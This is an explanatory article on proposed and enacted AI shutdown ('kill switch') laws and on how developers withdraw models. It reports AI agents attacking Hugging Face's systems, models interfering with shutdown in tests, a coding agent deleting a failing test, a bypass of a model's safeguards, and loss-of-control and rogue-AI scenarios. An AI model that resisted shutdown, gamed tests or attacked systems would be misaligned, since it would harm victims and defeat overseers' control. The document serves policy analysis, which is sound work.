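They were probably working from the introduced text or a summary of it. The bill's official short title was also misleading. In January 2026, nine months after the governor signed the bill, its entry in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still had a short title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* correctly reported that the legislature had removed the shutdown mandate. The codified provision, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), contains only the duty to have a policy.

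The Montana Legislature did pass a bill with "kill switch" in its title, but to restrict such devices. *SB 364* (2025) prohibits anyone from remotely activating a kill switch on personally owned property without a court order or warrant, with exceptions for subscriptions and the like. Legislators were mainly concerned about cars that companies can disable remotely, and both chambers approved the bill unanimously. "Your property is yours and should not be controlled by companies," its sponsor, Senator Kenneth Bogner, wrote after it passed. Nvidia raised essentially the same objection about chips that August.

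By 2026 Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were also considering right-to-compute bills. *Right to compute explained*, published by State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks that supports these laws, presents Montana's act as the model for Ohio's bill. It also presents the act as an example of pairing a right to compute with safeguards for infrastructure, "often through risk management policies and human oversight requirements". Montana's act includes a requirement for risk management policies but none for human oversight.

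## Who would be allowed to order a shutdown, and on what grounds?

SB 1047 left the decision to shut down a model to its developer and gave no official the power to order a shutdown. In 2026, lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento reopened the question of who should decide. That October, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier objected that lawmakers wanted kill switches while leaving it "dangerously unclear" who could use them, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the law and national security site Lawfare).

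SB 1047 left the decision of when to shut down to the developer's own safety plan, and limited the shutdown to training and the copies of the model that the developer controlled. The later proposals take very different approaches.

### What survived in SB 53

In June 2025, the expert group Newsom convened after the veto recommended keeping SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

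Senator Wiener wrote his next bill, SB 53, to carry out that report. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee, which had rewritten the SB 1047 clause a year earlier, proposed adding a much weaker version of that clause to SB 53. It would have required large developers to disclose whether they retained the ability to shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. A developer without that ability could have complied by saying so. The committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the proposal "a disclosure requirement only".

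The disclosure requirement might still have changed behaviour, since few companies would want to tell customers and insurers that they couldn't turn off their own product, but it was removed from the bill. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's published safety framework must cover, and shutdown is not one of them. The nearest is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The committee noted that the bill's disclosure requirements had been simplified to address opponents' concerns, but did not explain why the shutdown disclosure was removed. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

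A developer may still write a shutdown procedure into its framework, and SB 53 then requires the developer to follow it. The developer may later remove the procedure if it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The final text also covers fewer incidents. In the July version, losing control of a model counted as a critical safety incident if it caused death, injury or financial loss, but the September version left out financial loss. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and emptied a company's bank accounts, the developer might not have to report it unless the damage exceeded $1 billion, which would make it a catastrophe under the law.

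### The order of June 2026

The federal government then showed that it could take a model offline without a shutdown law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*.

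Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's view that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it. Export-control law is about who receives a technology, but a model can be dangerous in anybody's hands. The law also exempts most export-control decisions from the court review that federal agencies normally face.

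Commerce had asked for a partial cut-off, but Anthropic could not separate one group of users from another, so the cut-off was worldwide. A government that wants to order a partial shutdown therefore needs companies that can carry one out.

### Orders from Homeland Security

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The incident may explain when the bill was introduced and the attention it received, but it probably didn't prompt the bill itself, because the draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, before Hugging Face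 had made the attack public.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, provides for both a shutdown capability and a shutdown order. It covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The bill probably would not apply to a company that only published model weights without hosting the model.

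Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a new model from the duty during its first months, when the developer knows least about how it behaves in public, because the model earned nothing the year before. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the Secretary could fix this. But that power would also let the Secretary decide which companies were subject to the Secretary's own orders.

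Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention training runs. The department would also have to consider requiring more gradual measures:

- slowing the model down or giving it less computing power
- disabling one of its abilities
- suspending it
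- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

The Turkish news service Anadolu Agency reported that companies would be required to have some of these abilities, but the bill lets the department decide whether to require them.

The Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

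- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

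Examples of the last kind include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. Only the second kind requires harm. Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower in that something must already have happened, but broader in that it need not have been catastrophic.

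An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks that the company has complied, on site if necessary, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for orders. The 2010 "internet kill switch" bill was better on expiry because its emergency measures would have lapsed unless the government renewed them.

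Fines run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the larger fine would ruin it. But a company earning $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to switch the model off. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue for a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

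Supporters argued that the bill closed a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. He was right about American law, since California had vetoed a shutdown requirement and dropped a related disclosure requirement. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with a script for phoning Congress, wrongly lists mandatory testing before deployment among the bill's provisions.

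### A button for the companies

The AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the shutdown decision to the companies. An attempt to fast-track it through the Senate failed on 16 September, when Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. That procedure normally requires every senator's consent, so a single objection is little evidence of how a vote would have gone. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

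This approach largely avoids the risk of officials abusing a shutdown power, because it does not give them one. It answers the Lawfare question of who decides, but it does nothing about a company that has a working shutdown mechanism and does not want to use it.

Some people in the industry were open to such a requirement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC on 14 September that society might eventually want to pass rules on the subject (*AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*).

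### Newsom returns to the idea

Two days after Paul's objection, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His office promoted the idea, in quotation marks, in the headline of *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). An executive order cannot create powers over private companies that state law does not provide, and this one asked a panel to study the options. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) quoted Newsom blaming the federal government's "abject failure" to oversee AI.

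The four panel members were Jason Goldman, a former White House digital chief; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich of Stanford. Newsom's office released their recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November with the announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

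The panel recommended requiring developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, which goes further than SB 1047 did. It separately recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown, subject to court review.

The grounds for such an order are less clear. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* first described a power over systems that officials "deem dangerous", then said it would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go awry. Random Lengths News, a Los Angeles newspaper, mentioned only "an emergency". Requiring a refusal would always give the company the first chance to act, whereas officials who needed only to consider a model dangerous could step in while its developer was still investigating.

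A bill would have to settle who could order a shutdown and on what grounds. Legislators could introduce one when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, but Newsom's term ends in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would almost certainly decide whether to sign it.

### A judge decides first

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic, the target of the June order, had been promoting its own proposal, a draft federal bill, to lawmakers. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine AI companies and their models, and would have to warn the department within 72 hours of finding a serious enough danger. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model.

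Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and threaten about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The threshold applies to an imminent risk, so a judge could act before anybody was hurt. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* explains this, though its headline could be misread to mean that 50 people would have to die first.

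No other department, agency or officer could order a halt, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. That would rule out the Homeland Security order in the Lieu-Moran bill and, if "officer" includes state officials, California's as well. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the bill, which would stop Commerce from halting a model without first persuading a judge. That doesn't make it a bad idea, since the June order had shown what a department could do alone.

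### The proposals compared

| Measure | Who decides | Trigger | What stops | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The developer. A judge could intervene if the attorney general sued | Conditions in the developer's safety plan | Training, and all copies the developer controls | No official order to appeal |
| SB 53 (law since 2025) | The developer | None in the law | Nothing, unless the developer's framework promises it | No official order to appeal |
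| Export-control order (June 2026) | Commerce Department | No standard specific to AI | Foreigners' access, and in practice everyone's | Very limited court review |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Anything from single accounts to the whole system | Request to the Secretary, then an appeals court. The order stays in force |
| AI Emergency Button Act (fast-track blocked in the Senate) | The company | The company's judgement | The company's own models | No official order to appeal |
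| California panel (recommendation) | State officials | An emergency, probably one in which the company refuses to act | The dangerous model | Court review |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of about 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Release or continued operation of the model | The judge hears the case before anything stops |

Suppose a hosted model starts breaking into other firms' networks during ordinary use. Nobody has been hurt, losses so far are $5 million, and the company running the model wants a week to repair it without interrupting service.

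If a company's safety plan promised a shutdown in such a case, SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue and a judge order the company to keep its promise. SB 53 offers a weaker version of this remedy, but only if the company's framework contains such a promise. Kennedy's bill would let the company decide whether to shut down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could act on the first day, because a model pursuing a goal nobody intended counts as a loss of control even if it does little damage. In California, officials would probably have to ask the company to act and get a refusal. They would then have to decide whether a request for another week counts as a refusal. Anthropic's draft would be the hardest to use, because the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a model that had done $5 million of damage might soon do $1 billion or cause mass casualties.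 That might be true of a model that was spreading quickly, but there could be little evidence of it when a shutdown would help most.

All the proposals are reasonably clear on Klaassen and Frazier's question of who decides, but less clear on what would be shut down. The Lieu-Moran bill lists the possible measures in detail but does not say whether a "system" is one model, a family of models or a product built on them. If a company sells the same model through a chatbot, a coding tool and a hospital's records software, a careful order would have to specify which of these it covered.

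The hardest question is when a shutdown is justified. A precise threshold such as 10 deaths is easy to apply but may be met too late, while a broad one such as "unintended goal" lets officials act early but on very little evidence. Lieu and Moran use both, so the broad trigger effectively determines how far the power reaches. They also exclude structured testing, which makes it uncertain whether the attack on Hugging Face would have counted, since it began inside a test.

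### Misuse and delay

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the think tank that had opposed SB 1047, told Reason that the Homeland Security power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He gave no estimate, and nobody could have made one for a power that did not exist. But the text supports part of his worry. AI systems often pursue goals their developers did not intend. In a minor example, a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. A Secretary looking for a ground to act against a covered company could probably find one in such behavior, and the main restraint would then be the requirement that the order be proportionate.

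After a covered incident, an order could also require a company to suspend individual users' accounts that the Secretary had identified as posing a risk of breaking the law, or merely the company's terms of service. This would make sense against criminals directing the model but would be alarming if used against the government's critics. The bill gives suspended users no appeal of their own.

There is some evidence that officials might abuse such a power. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that a federal judge found this was likely unlawful retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. The case shows that courts can check a department that goes too far. But a shutdown works faster than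 a blacklist, and customers who left during a wrongful shutdown might not come back after the company won in court.

A short time limit would remove much of this danger. If an order lapsed after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it, the Secretary could still stop a model within the hour but could not keep it offline on a weak case. Neither the Lieu-Moran bill nor the export-control order had such a limit.

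Leaving the decision to companies carries the opposite risk. A company loses revenue for every hour its model is offline, while other people may bear most of the harm if it keeps running. Its engineers may honestly believe that a repair is close. The Lieu-Moran bill would let the government overrule them, but only once it knew about the problem, and companies would have 15 days to report an incident. A model that was copying itself could spread a long way in that time. The California panel would shorten the state's own 15-day reporting period to 48 hours, which may matter as much as the power to order a shutdown.

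Even the 48-hour limit depends on the company knowing what its model has done. Hugging Face announced the July attack several days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

Governments can delay too. Under the Lieu-Moran bill, the Secretary, who answers to the president, "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax, according to Truthout. An administration with that view might never use the power, or might use it for reasons unrelated to safety. Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic proposes, would help prevent that misuse but not inaction, because the Commerce Department would still have to bring the case.

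### Congress or the states

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the Lieu-Moran bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress took over in January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position, since House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post and would hold the majority.

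Congress could also restrict what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state shutdown order does not clearly fall into any of these categories, so California might keep that power but lose the reporting rules through which officials would learn when to use it. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject any bill that stopped states from going further than Congress, and was drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

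## What could a shutdown requirement achieve in practice?

A shutdown requirement could make developers better prepared to stop a hosted model, mainly by forcing them to settle in advance who decides, where the copies are and what customers will use instead. It would help much less with a danger nobody has noticed, and not at all with copies on other people's computers.

In September 2023, two months after Russell asked the Senate for a kill switch, O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Deployment Corrections*. They found very little public work on what a developer should do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. They borrowed from how cybersecurity teams handle intrusions: prepare, monitor, act, recover. Shutdown is the most drastic of the five kinds of measure they describe. The other four restrict who can use the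 model, how often, with which features, and for what purposes.

### The steps of a shutdown

Somebody first has to notice the problem. The warning may come from the developer's logs, an automated filter, a customer, an outside researcher or a victim. O'Brien and colleagues recommended a dedicated team, like the security operations centres that usually watch corporate networks around the clock. They expected the team to struggle with too much data, alarms that go off too often or too rarely, and attackers or models that evade monitoring.

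A law that only requires the ability to stop a model adds nothing at this point. SB 1047 would have added a little by making developers write down their conditions for a shutdown, since a company can only follow a condition it can check. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up from the same institute, lists preset thresholds and continuous logging and monitoring among the requirements for correcting a released model.

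Someone then has to decide whether to shut the model down. If the company has not named that person beforehand, it may spend the first hours working out who is allowed to take a major product offline. It also has commercial reasons to wait, including lost revenue, a damaged reputation, possible lawsuits and rivals who keep selling. A legal duty can help a good deal, because it puts the same burden on every competitor it covers and gives an employee who wants to stop the model firmer grounds than her own judgement. But if the company writes its own shutdown conditions and keeps them vague, she will still have to convince others that the model should be stopped.

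For failures that move too fast for people to meet and decide on a response, O'Brien and colleagues suggested letting software impose restrictions automatically, with people able to step in when the software misses something or the case needs thought. This works best for small restrictions, because wrongly suspending one account annoys one customer, while wrongly withdrawing a whole model can interrupt thousands of businesses.

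Blocking users is the quickest way to limit harm, and it can be selective. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company lets customers send its model many more requests per hour, and people start using it to run cyberattacks and a campaign against a small country's government. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the attackers.

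Selective blocking requires the developer to know who its users are. A developer can fairly easily identify its paying customers, but not people who reach the model through another company's app. A law could require developers to be able to cut off particular groups, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require them to be able to cut off accounts. Developers would then have to collect more information about their users, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

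Blocking users leaves the model running, and an AI agent working through a long task may not need another request to continue. To stop the model completely, the developer has to find every copy, including those on business partners' platforms. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Anthropic's Fable 5 to their cloud customers.

A shutdown requirement would probably do the most good by making developers prepare in advance. They need an up-to-date inventory of model copies and contracts that let them stop those copies, but both are tedious to maintain and useful only in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to include the possibility of restrictions in their customer agreements and to be careful with partners that hold model weights.

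Even a complete shutdown may leave work to do. An agent that has broken into a network may have stolen passwords or installed programs on other machines. These remain after the agent stops, so someone has to reset the passwords and clean the machines.

If the fault arose in training, the next model may have it too, so the developer may also need to halt training runs and internal tests. The AI Kill Switch Act does not address training, which matters because one of the two models that OpenAI first blamed for the attack on Hugging Face was still in internal testing, according to Anadolu Agency. An unreleased model has no sales, so the bill's revenue test might have excluded it.

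The developer must also secure the weights. Deleting them prevents anyone from stealing or restarting the model, but destroys evidence investigators need to find out what went wrong. O'Brien and colleagues included deletion and physical destruction among the options, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve the weights and operating records after an order. Preservation is the better default if security is good. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues urged governments to strengthen the protection of model weights. Developers need to do this work long before any emergency.

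Meanwhile, customers need a substitute, such as an older model, a competitor's model or a person doing the work by hand. O'Brien and colleagues propose helping safety-critical customers first. The developer can keep an older version ready, but only the customer can train its staff to work without AI, so a legal duty on developers can cover only part of this step. Montana's original bill would have covered the customer's part for infrastructure operators by requiring them to test a plan for running without AI.

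The last decision is when to restart. A duty to stop achieves little if the company can restart the model an hour later without fixing anything. The 2023 paper's list of shutdown measures includes a ban on returning the model to service until independent reviewers approve.

### OpenAI takes back an update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Over the weekend users posted examples of the new version praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything they wrote. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model received with every conversation, as a quick partial remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

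OpenAI had tested the update before release. The measurements looked good, and the company released it even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI then took three days to notice the problem and decide to reverse the update, and another day to finish reversing it.

A legal duty would have added very little. OpenAI controlled the model, still had the old version and faced public embarrassment for as long as it waited. Users lost almost nothing, since they got back the model they had been using the week before. The case is weak evidence about what would happen with a model that is both dangerous and profitable.

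### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a harder case because the government ordered it and the company disagreed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the Commerce Department's export-control order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model answered until shortly before 9:59pm, then returned an error that referred him to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. He lost access about four hours and forty minutes after the order. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later, but this is a rare outside measurement of how long a developer needs to withdraw a model that it did not expect to withdraw.

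The Amazon researchers whose report prompted the order had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that these abilities were not unusual. Anthropic tested its own weaker models and several competitors' models, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same demonstration.

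One of those models was Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension moved customers to a model that could do what had alarmed the government. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do the same, and an American order could not have switched it off.

Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor. The government also had some reason to be nervous. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and differed only in its safeguards, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials who learned of one way through the safeguards might reasonably have feared a wider one, though it is unclear whether they had evidence of that. On the night of the order, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally.

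Users lost access to Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, three days after its release. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, work in progress on the model ended in errors, new sessions opened on another Anthropic model, and requests from other companies' software failed until their programmers chose a replacement. Subscribers also lost most of a free trial due to run until 22 June. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, pointed out that the pause also affected customers in the United Kingdom.

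The lost access mattered most to people who defend computer networks. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that within days, about 100 cybersecurity leaders called for an end to the ban. They argued that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, offered a new model to fill the gap. Their complaint applies to stopping any model that is useful to both attackers and defenders, because defenders obey the order and lose the tool at once, while attackers can use whatever else is available.

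Anthropic and the department then worked on a repair. The company trained a new automated filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, about eighteen days after the suspension.

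The remedy was a filter, one of the milder measures on the 2023 list, and the shutdown lasted until it was built. That is a sensible use of a shutdown for a serious weakness, but Anthropic could have repaired a minor one while keeping the model in service. An official can choose between those options only if there is an agreed way to measure how serious a weakness is, and Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had none. It has proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it.

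A shutdown law would not have made the withdrawal much faster. The withdrawal might have been narrower if the law had required developers to be able to cut off defined groups of users, and better justified if it had required officials to state their evidence.

### The danger nobody has noticed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on Saturday, 11 July 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July and dated the detection to "earlier this week". Hugging Face knew by then that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose it was. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day (OpenAI,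 2026).

OpenAI could presumably have stopped these agents at any time, since they were its own models in its own test. But for the first nine days it did not know that it needed to, and by then Hugging Face had dealt with the attack. A shutdown capability alone would therefore have changed nothing. If monitoring had also raised an alarm on the Saturday, OpenAI might have ended the attack before Hugging Face had to.

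OpenAI later concluded that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, which cites the company's technical report. A rule requiring developers to investigate such behaviour and restrict the model until they understood it would have given them two months to act, whereas a shutdown requirement gave them a weekend at most.

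Attribution was a second gap. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, but it took five more days to learn who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In an earlier RAND exercise, participants played the US government's top security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out where the attack came from emerged as a key need, according to *Infinite Potential*. A victim can only ask for a shutdown if it knows whose model to shut down. Lawmakers could shorten that search at little expense by requiring each large developer to keep an emergency contact and check its logs when another company reports an attack by an AI agent.

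OpenAI also concluded that safeguards have to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". That suggests using the automatic triggers that O'Brien and colleagues discussed, at least for pausing a single agent or test, because a person who reads the alarm on Monday is too late to stop an attack that began on Saturday.

### Copies out of reach

Everything so far assumes that the developer holds every copy of the model. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their plan because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" on them. Stolen weights pose the same problem. A legal duty can only address such copies in advance, by requiring developers to secure closed models and to test open ones before publishing them.

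Copies beyond a developer's reach can also make a model that is still under control unsafe to run. In another of the paper's scenarios, the weights of a strong model leak, and people use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a better, hosted one. The hosted model then gives out dangerous information, including a way to make rabies airborne. Its developer considers keeping the service open for a few trusted customers, but attackers might use the leaked model to break into their accounts. The developer therefore withdraws the hosted model entirely, while the leaked one stays in circulation. The scenario is invented, but each step is plausible. It also shows how a shutdown requirement could fall hardest on the company that kept control of its weights.

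Many businesses would find it hard to say where AI runs in their systems. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is now on phones, laptops and networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. Most of the proposed laws are narrower and concern one developer's largest models, but her point holds for a national emergency in which the authorities do not know which model is at fault.

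### The cost to those who depend on the model

A shutdown can hurt people who had nothing to do with the danger. O'Brien and colleagues warned that in some industries it might lead to deaths or serious economic damage. A hospital that uses a model to write up doctors' notes could go back to typing them for a week. But if a hospital relies on a model to decide which scans a radiologist should read first, urgent cases might wait in the queue, and the hospital might no longer have enough staff to sort them by hand.

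Real withdrawals offer little evidence about harm of this kind, because the models were new. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for sending offensive messages. Meta took down Galactica, which generated scientific text and made things up, after three days. Fable 5 had also been available for three days when it was withdrawn. Few customers can have built anything essential on these models, and Anthropic's older models kept running throughout. Nobody has had to withdraw a model that thousands of organisations had relied on for two years, with no good substitute.

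The law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* advised clients not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio gave ITPro similar advice, and warned that a shutdown mechanism could itself cause economic harm if officials or companies used it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thought that smaller companies were more exposed because they tend to depend on the same few models. Barlet and Guccione work for companies that sell security products and have reason to stress the risk, but the advice is sound, if easy to ignore. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 per cent had no tested way to stop an AI agent in real time.

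O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers built on it. A developer could then have an excellent shutdown capability but be too reluctant to use it. A requirement to arrange substitutes may therefore do more for safety than a requirement to build a faster switch. If hospitals and power companies can move to an older model within the hour, the developer can justify acting on weaker evidence.

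When a danger spreads quickly, stopping the model promptly conflicts with giving customers time to switch systems. Giving a power company six hours to switch also leaves a misbehaving model running for six more hours. A developer can partly avoid this conflict by keeping the model running for a few approved customers and cutting off everyone else, but only if it is sure that the danger does not come through the approved customers.

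### A system that does not comply

Engineers can stop a hosted model without its cooperation, if necessary by cutting the power to the machines. The model's own behaviour matters more when it runs as an agent with access to other systems, or when the developer uses it to help run the monitoring and the servers. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree on whether this shows a tendency to resist control or only confusion about which of two conflicting instructions takes priority.

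Without waiting for an answer, lawmakers could require a shutdown mechanism that works without the model's help, with controls the model cannot alter and staff who practise using them. Of the proposals described so far, SB 1047 came closest because it required an outside auditor, but it did not require shutdown drills.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic losses of control into those that people could reverse at extreme cost and those that they could not reverse at all. For the second kind, it recommends investing immediately in ways to limit what an AI system could attack.

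In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined what governments could do about an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened human survival or the US government. He evaluated three measures, chosen because the United States could in principle carry them out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect.

One option was to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Near its peak strength, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large datacentres may have similar protection. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would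 take about 150 explosions, spaced out in time so that the atmosphere could recover between them.

Vermeer listed four conditions for a pulse attack to make sense. The pulse would have to damage enough equipment, which nobody can know without trying it. The United States would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. The attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people, who would lose much of the power and communications they needed to fight back. And other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what looked like a first strike.

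Shutting down the internet worldwide would mean disrupting the systems that route its traffic and translate its addresses, or physically disconnecting important equipment. This might slow the AI's spread and stop its copies from coordinating, but it would also cut off essential services. The shutdown would probably be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes.

The third measure was to use specialised AI against the rogue one, through programs that either compete with it for computing resources or hunt it down. Vermeer considered this more targeted but speculative, since people might lose control of the new AI too.

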